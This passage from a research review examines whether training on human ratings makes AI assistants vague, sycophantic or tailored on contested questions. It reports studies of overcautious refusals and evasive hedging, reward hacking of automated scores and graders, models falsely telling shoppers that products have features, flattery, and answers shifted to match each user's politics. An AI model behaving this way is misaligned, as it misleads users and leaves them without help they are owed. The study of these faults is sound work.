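The completeness ratings are still worrying, because readers rated the vague version about as complete as the original even though they learned less from it than its confident wording might suggest. They knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to notice what was missing. Users who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar policy are in much the same position.

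### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM also contains people's descriptions of their ideal assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed these descriptions from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, collected in late 2023. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and each of the other values was requested by less than a quarter of respondents. About 18% said that an AI should not be biased or try to influence people's opinions. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". About 10% asked for a variety of viewpoints, sources or cultures.

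Many also wanted the assistant to admit when it was unsure. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up." People were more divided over limits on what an AI may say. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% were in favour and 23% against, and some critics complained that answers were "watered down".

These requests describe something like the calibrated or balanced answer on rent control, not the vague one. But the responses averaged only 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Two people who coded a sample of them agreed only moderately. People may also reward things other than what they ask for.

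Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing the qualities PRISM participants said they valued with their reasons for preferring particular answers. Before using any models, participants scored the importance of several qualities out of 100. Summarising multiple viewpoints averaged 76, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54. After a conversation, participants scored how much each quality mattered in choosing their favourite answer, and the same two qualities averaged 66 and 67. Participants could mark a reason as not applicable, so the averages aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, balance seems to matter more to people in principle than when they judge particular answers.

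The ratings cover 29,347 answers. Up to four models replied to the same opening message, so Chen and colleagues could compare answers to the same question. They estimated how many points out of 100 a participant's rating changed when some feature of an answer increased by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between replies to the same message).

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
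|---|---|
| Greater length | +5.56 |
| More lists and headings | +1.93 |
| More phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| More refusals or AI disclaimers | -2.14 |

Cautious phrasing had no detectable effect on ratings, but refusals and disclaimers lowered them. In conversations about controversial topics, that penalty was 1.18 points smaller and the reward for length was 1.68 points larger. Together, these differences could favor long replies full of caveats that never reach a conclusion.

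It could equally fit a long, detailed, balanced reply, and counting phrases can't separate the two. The models also date from 2023, and people may have become less patient with caveats since then.

### The comparison nobody has made

The studies measure different preferences, and several combine more than one.

| Study | What people judged | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Ordinary answers, and answers from models told to be neutral | Perceived slant, and a mixture of liking ambivalence and disliking the other side's answer |
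| Stray and colleagues | Balanced, one-sided and default answers | Liking balance and disliking the other side's answer |
| Song and colleagues | Chatbots that opposed them, agreed with them or stayed balanced | Disliking opposition |
| Nahar and colleagues | True answers, false answers and refusals | Disliking the lack of an answer |
| Do and Geyer | Vague wording and false claims | Accepting vagueness when the alternative is an error |
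| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Nothing; they described an ideal assistant | A stated liking for balance and honesty |
| Chen and colleagues | Several answers to the same message | Reactions to cautious or refusing phrases, whatever the rest of the answer contains |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | The same answer more than once | How stable the ratings are |

None of these studies directly measures whether people like vagueness, which would require showing them a vague answer and a detailed balanced answer to the same question. Stray and colleagues' materials would make this easy. A researcher could delete the two paragraphs of argument from their balanced answers and keep the opening about different perspectives and the closing about trade-offs. The shortened answers would need some padding, because people rate longer answers higher.

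If both sides rated the padded version as highly as the original, ratings would not reward an assistant for including the arguments. If they rated it lower, their preference for balance would discourage vagueness, at least when the model produces a detailed, balanced answer for them to choose. Running the test with and without a note that the padded answer contains no arguments would show whether people accept vagueness or fail to notice it.

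## Does training on ratings teach models to hedge?

Training on ratings has produced evasive assistants at least once. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to make models both helpful and harmless. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the model might recommend therapy if a user expressed any displeasure.

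The problem came partly from how Anthropic collected the ratings. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the more harmful reply, which training then taught the model to avoid. "I can't answer that" scores very well on harmlessness, and a model only has to recognise a risky question to say it. The harmlessness ratings also taught the model little about what a very good reply looks like, such as one that explains what is wrong with a request. By the end of training, the model's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the rating data, but its helpfulness scores were ordinary.

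So ratings can make a model evasive. Here, that happened because the crowdworkers were all looking for harm and refusals contained none, not because they disagreed with each other.

Anthropic partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness questions in training. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness and that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In the paper's new method, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies using a short list of written principles. An AI model then used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. The resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests, and crowdworkers preferred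 it to the earlier ones.

Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies when they compared assistants. This instruction reduced the earlier harmless model's lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful. How much raters reward evasion therefore depends partly on what developers ask them to look for.

### Weasel words after training

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured vague wording before and after RLHF. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They looked for four forms of it:

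- Weasel words are ambiguous phrases that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say" or "it could be argued".
- Empty rhetoric is fluent text that contains no facts or advice the reader can use.
- Paltering means misleading people with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence.

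Weasel words are the closest of these to strategic vagueness. The vague answer on rent control would probably count as an example, since "may help in some situations" doesn't specify any situations. The calibrated answer shouldn't, because its hedges come with study counts that a reader can check.

Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models that had been trained, in an earlier study of shopping assistants, to satisfy customers immediately. The tests covered shopping, advice from 100 kinds of assistant, and political questions, and an AI judge labelled the replies.

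| Increase after RLHF | Shopping | Other advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of shopping replies got the top rating after training. On political questions, weasel words increased more than any other form, as the hypothesis predicts. But the training rewarded satisfaction with shopping advice, so raters who disagreed about politics can't have caused the increase. The model seems to have learned a habit that pleased shoppers and carried it over to political questions.

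Researchers could test whether disagreement among raters makes a model vague by training two copies on the same answers about rent control. Tenants alone would rate the answers for one copy, and both tenants and landlords would rate them for the other. If only the second copy became vague, disagreement would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would probably be something the two groups of raters share, such as their instructions.

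The labels in *Machine Bullshit* are also uncertain. When people looked for the same four forms, their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed.

Liang and colleagues also tested five larger models that companies had already released. Weasel words were the most common of the four forms in political replies. On questions of political opinion, they appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's, with the other models in between. The researchers suggest that the models use ambiguous language to avoid taking a position on divisive claims. The study didn't compare these models with versions from before training on ratings, so it can't establish whether ratings or company rules taught them to use such language.

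A conflict of interest can make models vaguer even without further training. When models were prompted to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four forms became more common. Weasel words increased by 13.9% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies.

For shoppers, though, paltering (misleading people with selective truths) was a greater danger than vagueness. The harm associated with it nearly doubled after RLHF. Weasel words were associated with slightly worse purchases before RLHF but had no detectable effect afterwards.

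### Sharper messages win simulated votes

If approval favours vagueness, a model that learns from voters' choices should write vaguer campaign messages. El and Zou (2025) came close to testing this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. Each model wrote two messages per candidate, and 20 voters simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. They then trained each model on the messages that most voters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

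The trained models won between 52.4% and 54.9% of votes against their original versions, and their messages became sharper. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without saying who was threatening it. After training, the message attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The share of messages with populist language rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama. The share with disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama.

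El and Zou repeated the experiment but replaced the voters' biographies with their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Populist language increased again, but disinformation in election messages did not change on average.

This is evidence against a general rule that training on approval makes models cautious. A message that attacks the left will put off left-wing voters, and a model trying to offend nobody would have kept the original wording. But El and Zou didn't measure vagueness, and a message that attacks opponents can still be vague about policy. For example, a candidate who promises to "stand up to greedy landlords" shows whose side they are on without saying what limit on rents they want.

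The electorate also differed from the one in the hypothesis. El and Zou did not divide it into opposing camps, and voters played by a single AI model may have more similar tastes than real people. If most voters like the same kind of message, a model gains little by making its message vague. Each biography also identified the candidate the model was writing for, whereas an assistant answering a question about rent control isn't given a side.

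In the same study, models that wrote sales pitches became both vaguer and more specific. The original pitch for a watch case didn't mention what it was made of. After training on customers' choices, the model wrote "high-quality materials". After training on their comments as well, it wrote "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description. Real people preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou didn't test the election messages on real people.

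### Scores that reward covering every possibility

Models can also learn to be vague from an automatic score, without anybody rating their answers. The clearest example is *CoRe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model built at TikTok to rewrite people's searches. When someone searches just after watching a video, the model uses that video to guess what they want and writes a fuller query. It received a higher reward when the new query was a closer match for videos users had clicked on than for videos they had ignored.

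During a pilot, the rewritten queries grew longer each week. The model had learned to hedge by adding several things the user might mean, so it might turn "jaguar" into "jaguar big cat or jaguar car review". The videos that users clicked on covered a wider range of interests than those they ignored, so adding more interests to a query raised its match with the clicked videos and hardly changed its match with the others. The system also cut queries off at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring them, so the model wasn't penalized for exceeding the limit.

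The reward kept rising, and the team noticed the problem only because it also tracked length. A small penalty reduced the problem. Under the published formula, a 30-token query that hit the limit would lose about 3% of its reward. In a controlled comparison, the penalty cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of queries that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. The match with clicked videos improved slightly.

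The clicks came from many users with different interests, so this resembles a candidate appealing to voters who want different things. But Wen and colleagues attribute the effect partly to a scoring model that gave higher scores to matching words. The rewritten queries also went to a search engine, so no reader could find them evasive.

Rewarding accuracy can also make answers less informative. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web pages. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer consisting of one true claim scores 100%, while one with 45 true claims and 5 false ones scores 90%. Models trained on this reward learned to give shorter, less detailed answers.

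Rewarding the number of true claims as well created a new problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers' solution was a reward with three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

Here $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $B$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and overall quality count. With this reward, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and answers contained 23% more true claims. The AI judge rated the answers at least as helpful as before. Training for accuracy had discouraged detail only because the earlier reward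 gave no credit for detail.

Detailed marking criteria don't solve the problem if the grader applies them loosely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with an AI grader checking each answer against a list of criteria. It counted credit for a criterion as wrong if three stronger AI judges all rejected it. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

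In 21.1% of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, it accepted an answer on the right general topic that didn't make the precise claim, which would reward vagueness. But in another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim and left out a required reason, contrast or qualification, so a model could also earn credit while omitting a necessary caveat. Even with the strong grader, training mostly improved completeness, while correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The criteria behind these gains were associated with longer answers that made more claims, which is a different fault from hedging.

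### AI judges take sides

AI judges that favoured neutral answers could make assistants vaguer even if human raters didn't. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering the questions, the models could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable, and they were often neutral. As judges, they compared an answer arguing "yes" with one arguing "no", and could declare a tie. All five took sides more often in these comparisons than in their own answers.

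An AI judge with consistent preferences is like a group of raters who all agree. If it valued the rent-control answers as tenants do, it would usually choose "yes" over the vague answer. Replacing a divided group of raters with this judge would make the assistant more one-sided, not vaguer.

But the judges in this experiment only compared one-sided answers. A judge that prefers "yes" to "no" might still prefer a vague answer to both. There are some signs that it wouldn't. Radharapu and colleagues found that the quality of the reasoning affected the judges' ratings, and that judges often declared a tie when both answers were well argued. GPT-4o also gave very low scores to one-word answers. A vague answer contains little reasoning to reward, although polished wording might make up for that.

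The neutral answers also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o often picked a side when it wasn't given an explicit neutral option. How noncommittal a model appears can therefore depend on the choices researchers offer it.

### Too sure about facts, too guarded about values

In the shopping experiment, RLHF made the models use more weasel words, but it also made them much more confident. Liang and colleagues controlled whether the assistant had information showing that a product had the feature a customer wanted. The table shows one Llama model's answers to customers before and after RLHF.

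| What the assistant knew | What it told the customer | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | Unknown | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| The product lacks it | Unknown | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The other Llama model changed in much the same way. If ratings always favoured hedging, "unknown" should have become more common.

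The models had mainly stopped reporting their doubts, rather than simply becoming worse at judging what was true. Liang and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and compared them with what it told customers. The claims matched the beliefs much less closely after RLHF than before.

Hedging and overconfidence can appear in the same sentence. In one test, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the assistant had no information about the screen type of two of the three models. Before RLHF, it said so. Afterwards, it said those two "could potentially deliver" better picture quality, with deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. "Could potentially" is a hedge, but the sentence still makes the customer more hopeful than the facts justify.

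One reward model can teach an assistant to be confident on some questions and vague on others, because it scores each answer in the context of the question. Suppose shoppers value "yes, it has an OLED screen" at 1 and "I don't know" at 0.4, and can't check whether the screen is OLED. At a sensitivity of 2, they choose the confident answer 77% of the time. They all want the same good news, so no group prefers the opposite answer. On whether a city should introduce rent control, tenants and landlords want opposite answers, so a vague answer that both groups value fairly highly can score higher than either. In both cases, raters reward the answer that pleases them, regardless of how much information the model has.

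Hedging may depend on whether raters want the same answer, rather than on whether the question is about facts or values. Questions about conspiracy theories have factual answers, but they divide people. When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini such questions in bad faith, 91% of its replies contained weasel words. Conversely, a model might be overconfident about a value that nearly all its raters share.

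Overconfidence isn't inevitable either. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, RLHF improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The company had told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose honest answers, which probably helped. People can reward honesty if they look for it and can recognise it, but shoppers who can't see a product's features can't tell an honest answer from a confident guess.

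An assistant with both habits might say, "Rent control reduces construction. Whether your city should adopt it is a complex question." The first sentence overstates the evidence, since some of the studies Kholodilin counted didn't find this effect. The second doesn't explain what the choice depends on. A hedge count for the whole reply would be moderate and hide both faults, so researchers need to score the factual claims and the value judgment separately.

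## Why be vague when each user can be told something different?

An AI assistant talks to one user at a time, and usually nobody else reads the reply. It can tell a tenant that it supports a rent cap and a landlord that it opposes one. A candidate speaking on television can't do this, because both groups hear the same speech. If users give high ratings to answers that agree with them, training should produce tailored answers instead of vague ones, because no answer has to satisfy both sides.

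The rent-control example shows roughly how much an assistant would need to know about a user. When the vague answer is worth 0.7 to everybody, "yes" scores higher once about 70% of raters are tenants. But the reward model scores each answer together with the conversation that led to it, so the raters who matter are those who had similar conversations. If a user complains about "my landlord", and 70% of people who say such things want rent control, agreeing with that user scores higher than being vague, even if the public is evenly divided.

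### How private messages win an unwinnable election

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) describes a challenger who can win an election with private messages but not with public ones. Policies lie on a line from -1 to 1, and the status quo is 0. Only the challenger knows which policy they would bring in, and voters start out thinking every policy is equally likely. The challenger can be vague but can't lie, so each message is a range of policies that includes the true one.

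Suppose left-wing voters have an ideal point of -0.2, right-wing voters have one of 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups. If losses equal squared distance, a voter with ideal point $v$ prefers the challenger to the status quo when

$$2v \times \text{expected policy} > \text{expected square of the policy}$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so left-wing voters will support the challenger only if they expect a policy to the left of 0, and right-wing voters only if they expect one to the right. Voters who all hear the same message expect the same policy, so at least one group will reject the challenger, whose chance of winning with a public campaign is zero.

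In a private campaign, the challenger tells left-wing voters whether the policy is between -0.4 and 0.2, and tells right-wing voters whether it is between -0.4 and 0.8. When the policy is between -0.4 and 0.2, both answers are yes. Left-wing voters then expect -0.1 on average and right-wing voters expect 0.2, which is just enough for each group to accept the challenger, so the challenger wins 30% of the time. If the policy turns out to be 0.1, left-wing voters have accepted something worse for them than the status quo, although nobody lied to them.

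Both messages are vague. Privacy helps the challenger, who can be vague in a different way with each group, so in this model the challenger uses tailoring and vagueness together. Polarisation also helps the challenger, whose chance of winning rises to 34% if right-wing voters' ideal point moves from 0.4 to 0.5.

Publishing every message would remove the advantage of targeting, because voters on both sides would again expect the same policy and disagree about it. Facebook gave a British parliamentary committee 1,433 targeted adverts from the Vote Leave campaign, but only in 2018, two years after the Brexit referendum.

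The result holds only if voters can verify the messages and one side is better at targeting than the other. Targeting can't swing this kind of election if campaigns can say whatever they like. If both candidates target voters equally well, Titova expects voters to end up fully informed.

An assistant can tell people different things more easily than the challenger can. It will never carry out a policy, so a tenant who hears "yes" and a landlord who hears "no" won't later discover which answer was true. Users may also assume that an assistant's agreement is sincere, whereas Titova's voters know that the challenger wants their support and allow for this when they read a message. Nobody is likely to publish millions of private conversations, but researchers can check for inconsistent answers by posing as users with different views and comparing the replies.

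### Why thumbs-up data led to flattery

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably helped make the April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The thumbs data was only part of the cause. The update combined several changes, including some to memory and data freshness, and each had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

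The model clearly took the user's side in these answers, so they were not vague. It probably did so because the person rating each answer was also the person who had asked the question. When a tenant gives an answer a thumbs-up, the developer learns only that the tenant liked it, because no landlord sees that answer or marks it down. This explanation goes beyond OpenAI's account, which doesn't discuss hedging or politics. The same update could have made political answers vaguer without OpenAI reporting it.

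OpenAI's checks were poorly suited to finding the problem, and none of them tested for sycophancy at that stage. The automated test results looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. User satisfaction can't show whether a model tailors its answers to each user, because each user may be satisfied with a different answer.

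OpenAI also said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. Users who disagree about how the assistant should behave could then use different versions instead of one compromise. This could also make it easier to tailor answers to each user, as could memory, which OpenAI found had worsened sycophancy in some cases.

A later experiment suggests that people still prefer agreeable assistants, to some extent. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions. People rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable one. They also found it less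 satisfying than the other three.

But the agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one, so making a model more sycophantic than it already is may earn little extra approval. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or its tone.

The researchers gave each version 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling the two sides of a conflict, and presented the two stories separately. The ordinary version told both parties that they weren't at fault in 25% of pairs, and the most agreeable version did so in 63%. The agreeable versions were also more indirect, avoiding open disagreement in about 90% of replies to personal questions and opinions, compared with 54% for the accuracy-first version. An assistant can evidently be both flattering and evasive in the same conversation.

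### Six assistants and 7,500 conversations

Timoneda tested whether six AI systems tailor their political answers by having them talk with users who differed only in their views. In the conversations about abortion, a scripted user sent seven messages that revealed one of five randomly assigned positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other users asked without revealing any views. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and type of user, for a total of 7,500.

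Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The mirroring slope is how many points an answer moves towards the user's side for each step along the five-step range of views. It excludes noncommittal answers, except in the last column of the table, which counts them as 5.

| System | Noncommittal answers | Positions given to strong conservatives | Positions given to strong liberals | Mirroring slope | Slope counting noncommittal answers as 5 |
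|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | none | none |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and it tailored its answers to the user's politics. They averaged 8.40 for strong liberals, roughly "legal in nearly all cases", and 4.82 for strong conservatives, a compromise position. DeepSeek rarely answered, but its few answers ranged from 0.09 for strong conservatives to 8.21 for liberal users. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strong conservatives and only 3% of the time with everyone else. Some of the positions it gave strong conservatives leaned liberal and others leaned conservative.

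So five of the six systems usually avoided the question, even though users had made clear which answer would please them. The systems could also identify users' politics. When users later asked where they stood on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), Grok placed strong conservatives at 0.06 on average and strong liberals at 9.78. If users' approval were the only influence, the systems should have agreed with them more often. They may not have done so because of company rules, or because people like balance on such questions almost as much as agreement, as Stray and colleagues found.

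An assistant can also agree with a user repeatedly and then avoid a direct question. In an extra analysis, Timoneda had the judges score the replies to users' opening statements about abortion. By the last statement, DeepSeek and Mistral had given users plenty of support for their own views. DeepSeek's replies by then averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems avoided about three-quarters of the direct questions that followed. Grok, by contrast, argued with strong liberals from the start.

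To check that the systems could tailor their answers, Timoneda repeated the experiment with pineapple on pizza. Every system moved towards the user's opinion. Claude averaged 8.2 out of 10 in favour of pineapple with users who loved it and 4.5 with users who hated it. Mistral still avoided 58% of the initial questions, but when it did answer, it moved towards the user's opinion too. An inability to adapt therefore doesn't explain the systems' restraint on abortion.

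On settled topics, most systems gave everyone the same answer. All six condemned Nazism whether or not the user sympathised with it. On climate change, the average answers of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral differed by less than 0.2 points between the strongest sceptics and users most convinced by the evidence. Grok scored 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing but 6.78 with strong sceptics, and between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright. Gemma's answers followed the science when it took a position, but it avoided taking one with sceptics almost half the time.

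The same system can behave differently on two contested topics. DeepSeek avoided only 35% of questions about Catalan independence, and its average answer ranged from 1.74 for strong opponents to 9.81 for strong supporters. It took a position in just 19% of its initial answers, but in at least 95% once the user pressed, and those positions were tailored to the user.

The design has several weaknesses for studying vagueness:

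- Gemma's initial replies on abortion were long accounts of both sides, which count the same as an empty reply.
- Some slopes rest on very few answers, such as 65 for Claude and 122 for Grok, compared with 649 for GPT. On abortion, only GPT's slope survives if the missing answers all go against the pattern. A less severe check supports every slope except Claude's.
- The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems under test. They agreed on 93.9% of classifications, and using either one alone hardly changes the main results. But the human check used answers from an earlier pilot.
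- Timoneda didn't use the consumer apps, whose system prompts may change the answers.

### Why conservatives may see more tailoring

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that models adapted much more to conservatives than to progressives. They gave six models multiple-choice survey questions, sometimes with an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table covers 500 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans.

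| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative opening moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one, on a finer measure of distance from each party's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models already leaned left and had little room to move further left. Models that started further left also tended to move further right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak support for their explanation, since there were only six models and those that start further left have further to move.

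The models also seemed to treat anonymous users as liberal. When asked which answer an anonymous user wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. A model's apparent opinion may therefore already be tailored to an imagined user. But Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's stated reasons may not match how it produced the answer.

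GPT-5.5 was less lopsided in Timoneda's conversations about abortion, where its answers moved from a default of 6.79 by about 2.0 points for strong conservatives and 1.6 for strong liberals. The survey's multiple-choice format may also explain why it produced so much tailoring, since it leaves little room for the noncommittal answers that most systems gave on abortion.

### What each answer costs, and when to expect it

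Timoneda explains the differences by the drawbacks each kind of answer has for the developer. Anyone can quote a clear answer on abortion as the company's position. Agreeing with each user largely avoids that, but it means telling different users different things, which looks like manipulation once somebody notices. A noncommittal answer avoids both problems but is less helpful.

These risks vary by topic. Few people would accuse a company of manipulation because its assistant agreed with each user about pizza, and a clear answer on climate change is easy to defend because the evidence is strong. The risks also vary by developer. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", while xAI's leaders promoted Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke".

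A user can tell that an assistant has avoided a question, but not that it answered the same question for somebody else, so answering selectively carries little risk. Timoneda therefore expects company rules to restrain what an assistant says more than which users it answers, which fits Claude's behaviour on abortion.

The argument explains differences between topics better than differences between companies. It implies that a very widely used assistant should be especially cautious, because more people are looking for something to quote. Yet GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion far more often than any other assistant in the comparison. The argument also doesn't depend on ratings, since a company that feared bad publicity could get the same noncommittal answers by writing a rule against taking sides.

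The evidence suggests when to expect each kind of answer. An assistant is most likely to give everyone the same answer when evidence or a widely shared norm protects the developer, even if the user dislikes the answer. Tailoring is most likely when the assistant can infer the user's views, the user also rates the answer, and nobody compares conversations. Vagueness is more likely when the assistant has no information about the user, or when raters with opposing views judge the same answer. The same is true when many people will read one reply, as in a group chat, or when the developer worries more about being quoted than about being unhelpful.

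If assistants are vague mainly to avoid displeasing strangers, they should take more positions once they know the user. Timoneda's conversations about Catalonia give this idea mixed support. DeepSeek's answers were noncommittal 74% of the time with users who had revealed nothing, and 18% to 35% of the time with users who had talked about the issue first. But it was just as forthcoming with undecided users, who had given it no side to agree with, so the longer conversation may have mattered more than the user's opinion. Claude took a position less often with users who had talked about the issue first, in 10 of 750 answers (1.3%), compared with 18% of its answers to strangers.

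## Have assistants become vaguer, and is user feedback the cause?

Assistants have not become steadily vaguer about politics. In a comparison of more than 20 releases, scores for helpfulness on political requests rose and fell, and the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested scored higher than those companies' early ones. Company rules, government pressure and fear of lawsuits could all explain some of these changes. Researchers have shown that a company's written instructions can make an assistant more guarded, but the evidence that user feedback does so is much weaker.

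### Scores that rise and fall

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They paired 50 people and ideas associated with the American left with counterparts on the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to praise and criticise both members of each pair, using requests such as "Tell me how bad gun control is."

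An AI judge graded each reply as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful. A reply lost marks if it refused, hedged, moralised or presented both sides without reaching a conclusion. The judge also compared the tone and framing of the two replies in each pair, which gave a second score for even treatment.

| Release | Helpfulness | Even treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 28.4% |
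| GPT-4.1 | 66.8% | 27.6% |
| o3 | 87.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 3 | 78.5% | 30.4% |
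| Grok 4 | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 82.7% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% |

Helpfulness scores for OpenAI's models and Claude have not fallen steadily from one release to the next, as they would if the assistants were steadily becoming vaguer. OpenAI's score rose by 35 points between GPT-4o and o3, fell by 36 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and had regained more than 25 by GPT-5.5. Claude's score rose sharply after Claude 3 Opus and then hardly changed.

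Starting the series in 2025 gives a different result. The latest OpenAI, Google and xAI models in the table score 11 to 16 points below their company's best. This is weak evidence of a decline, because any model released after a company's best-scoring one is bound to score lower. But the drop could reflect a real change, since companies were paying more attention to political neutrality by late 2025.

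The two scores together give some idea of what kind of caution a model shows. A model that is cautious about everything scores low on helpfulness, but it treats both sides alike, so it scores high on even treatment. Claude 3 Opus fits this description, with the lowest helpfulness in the table and the most even treatment. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit it, because it scored below GPT-5 on both measures.

Some of GPT-5.2's caution may therefore have been selective. An example of selective caution comes from GPT-5.5, which listed ten kinds of harm when asked to attack Christianity but declined to attack Islam in the same way and offered narrower criticisms instead. A candidate who blurs a position to keep everyone's vote has no reason to be more guarded about one side than the other.

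### What the helpfulness score misses

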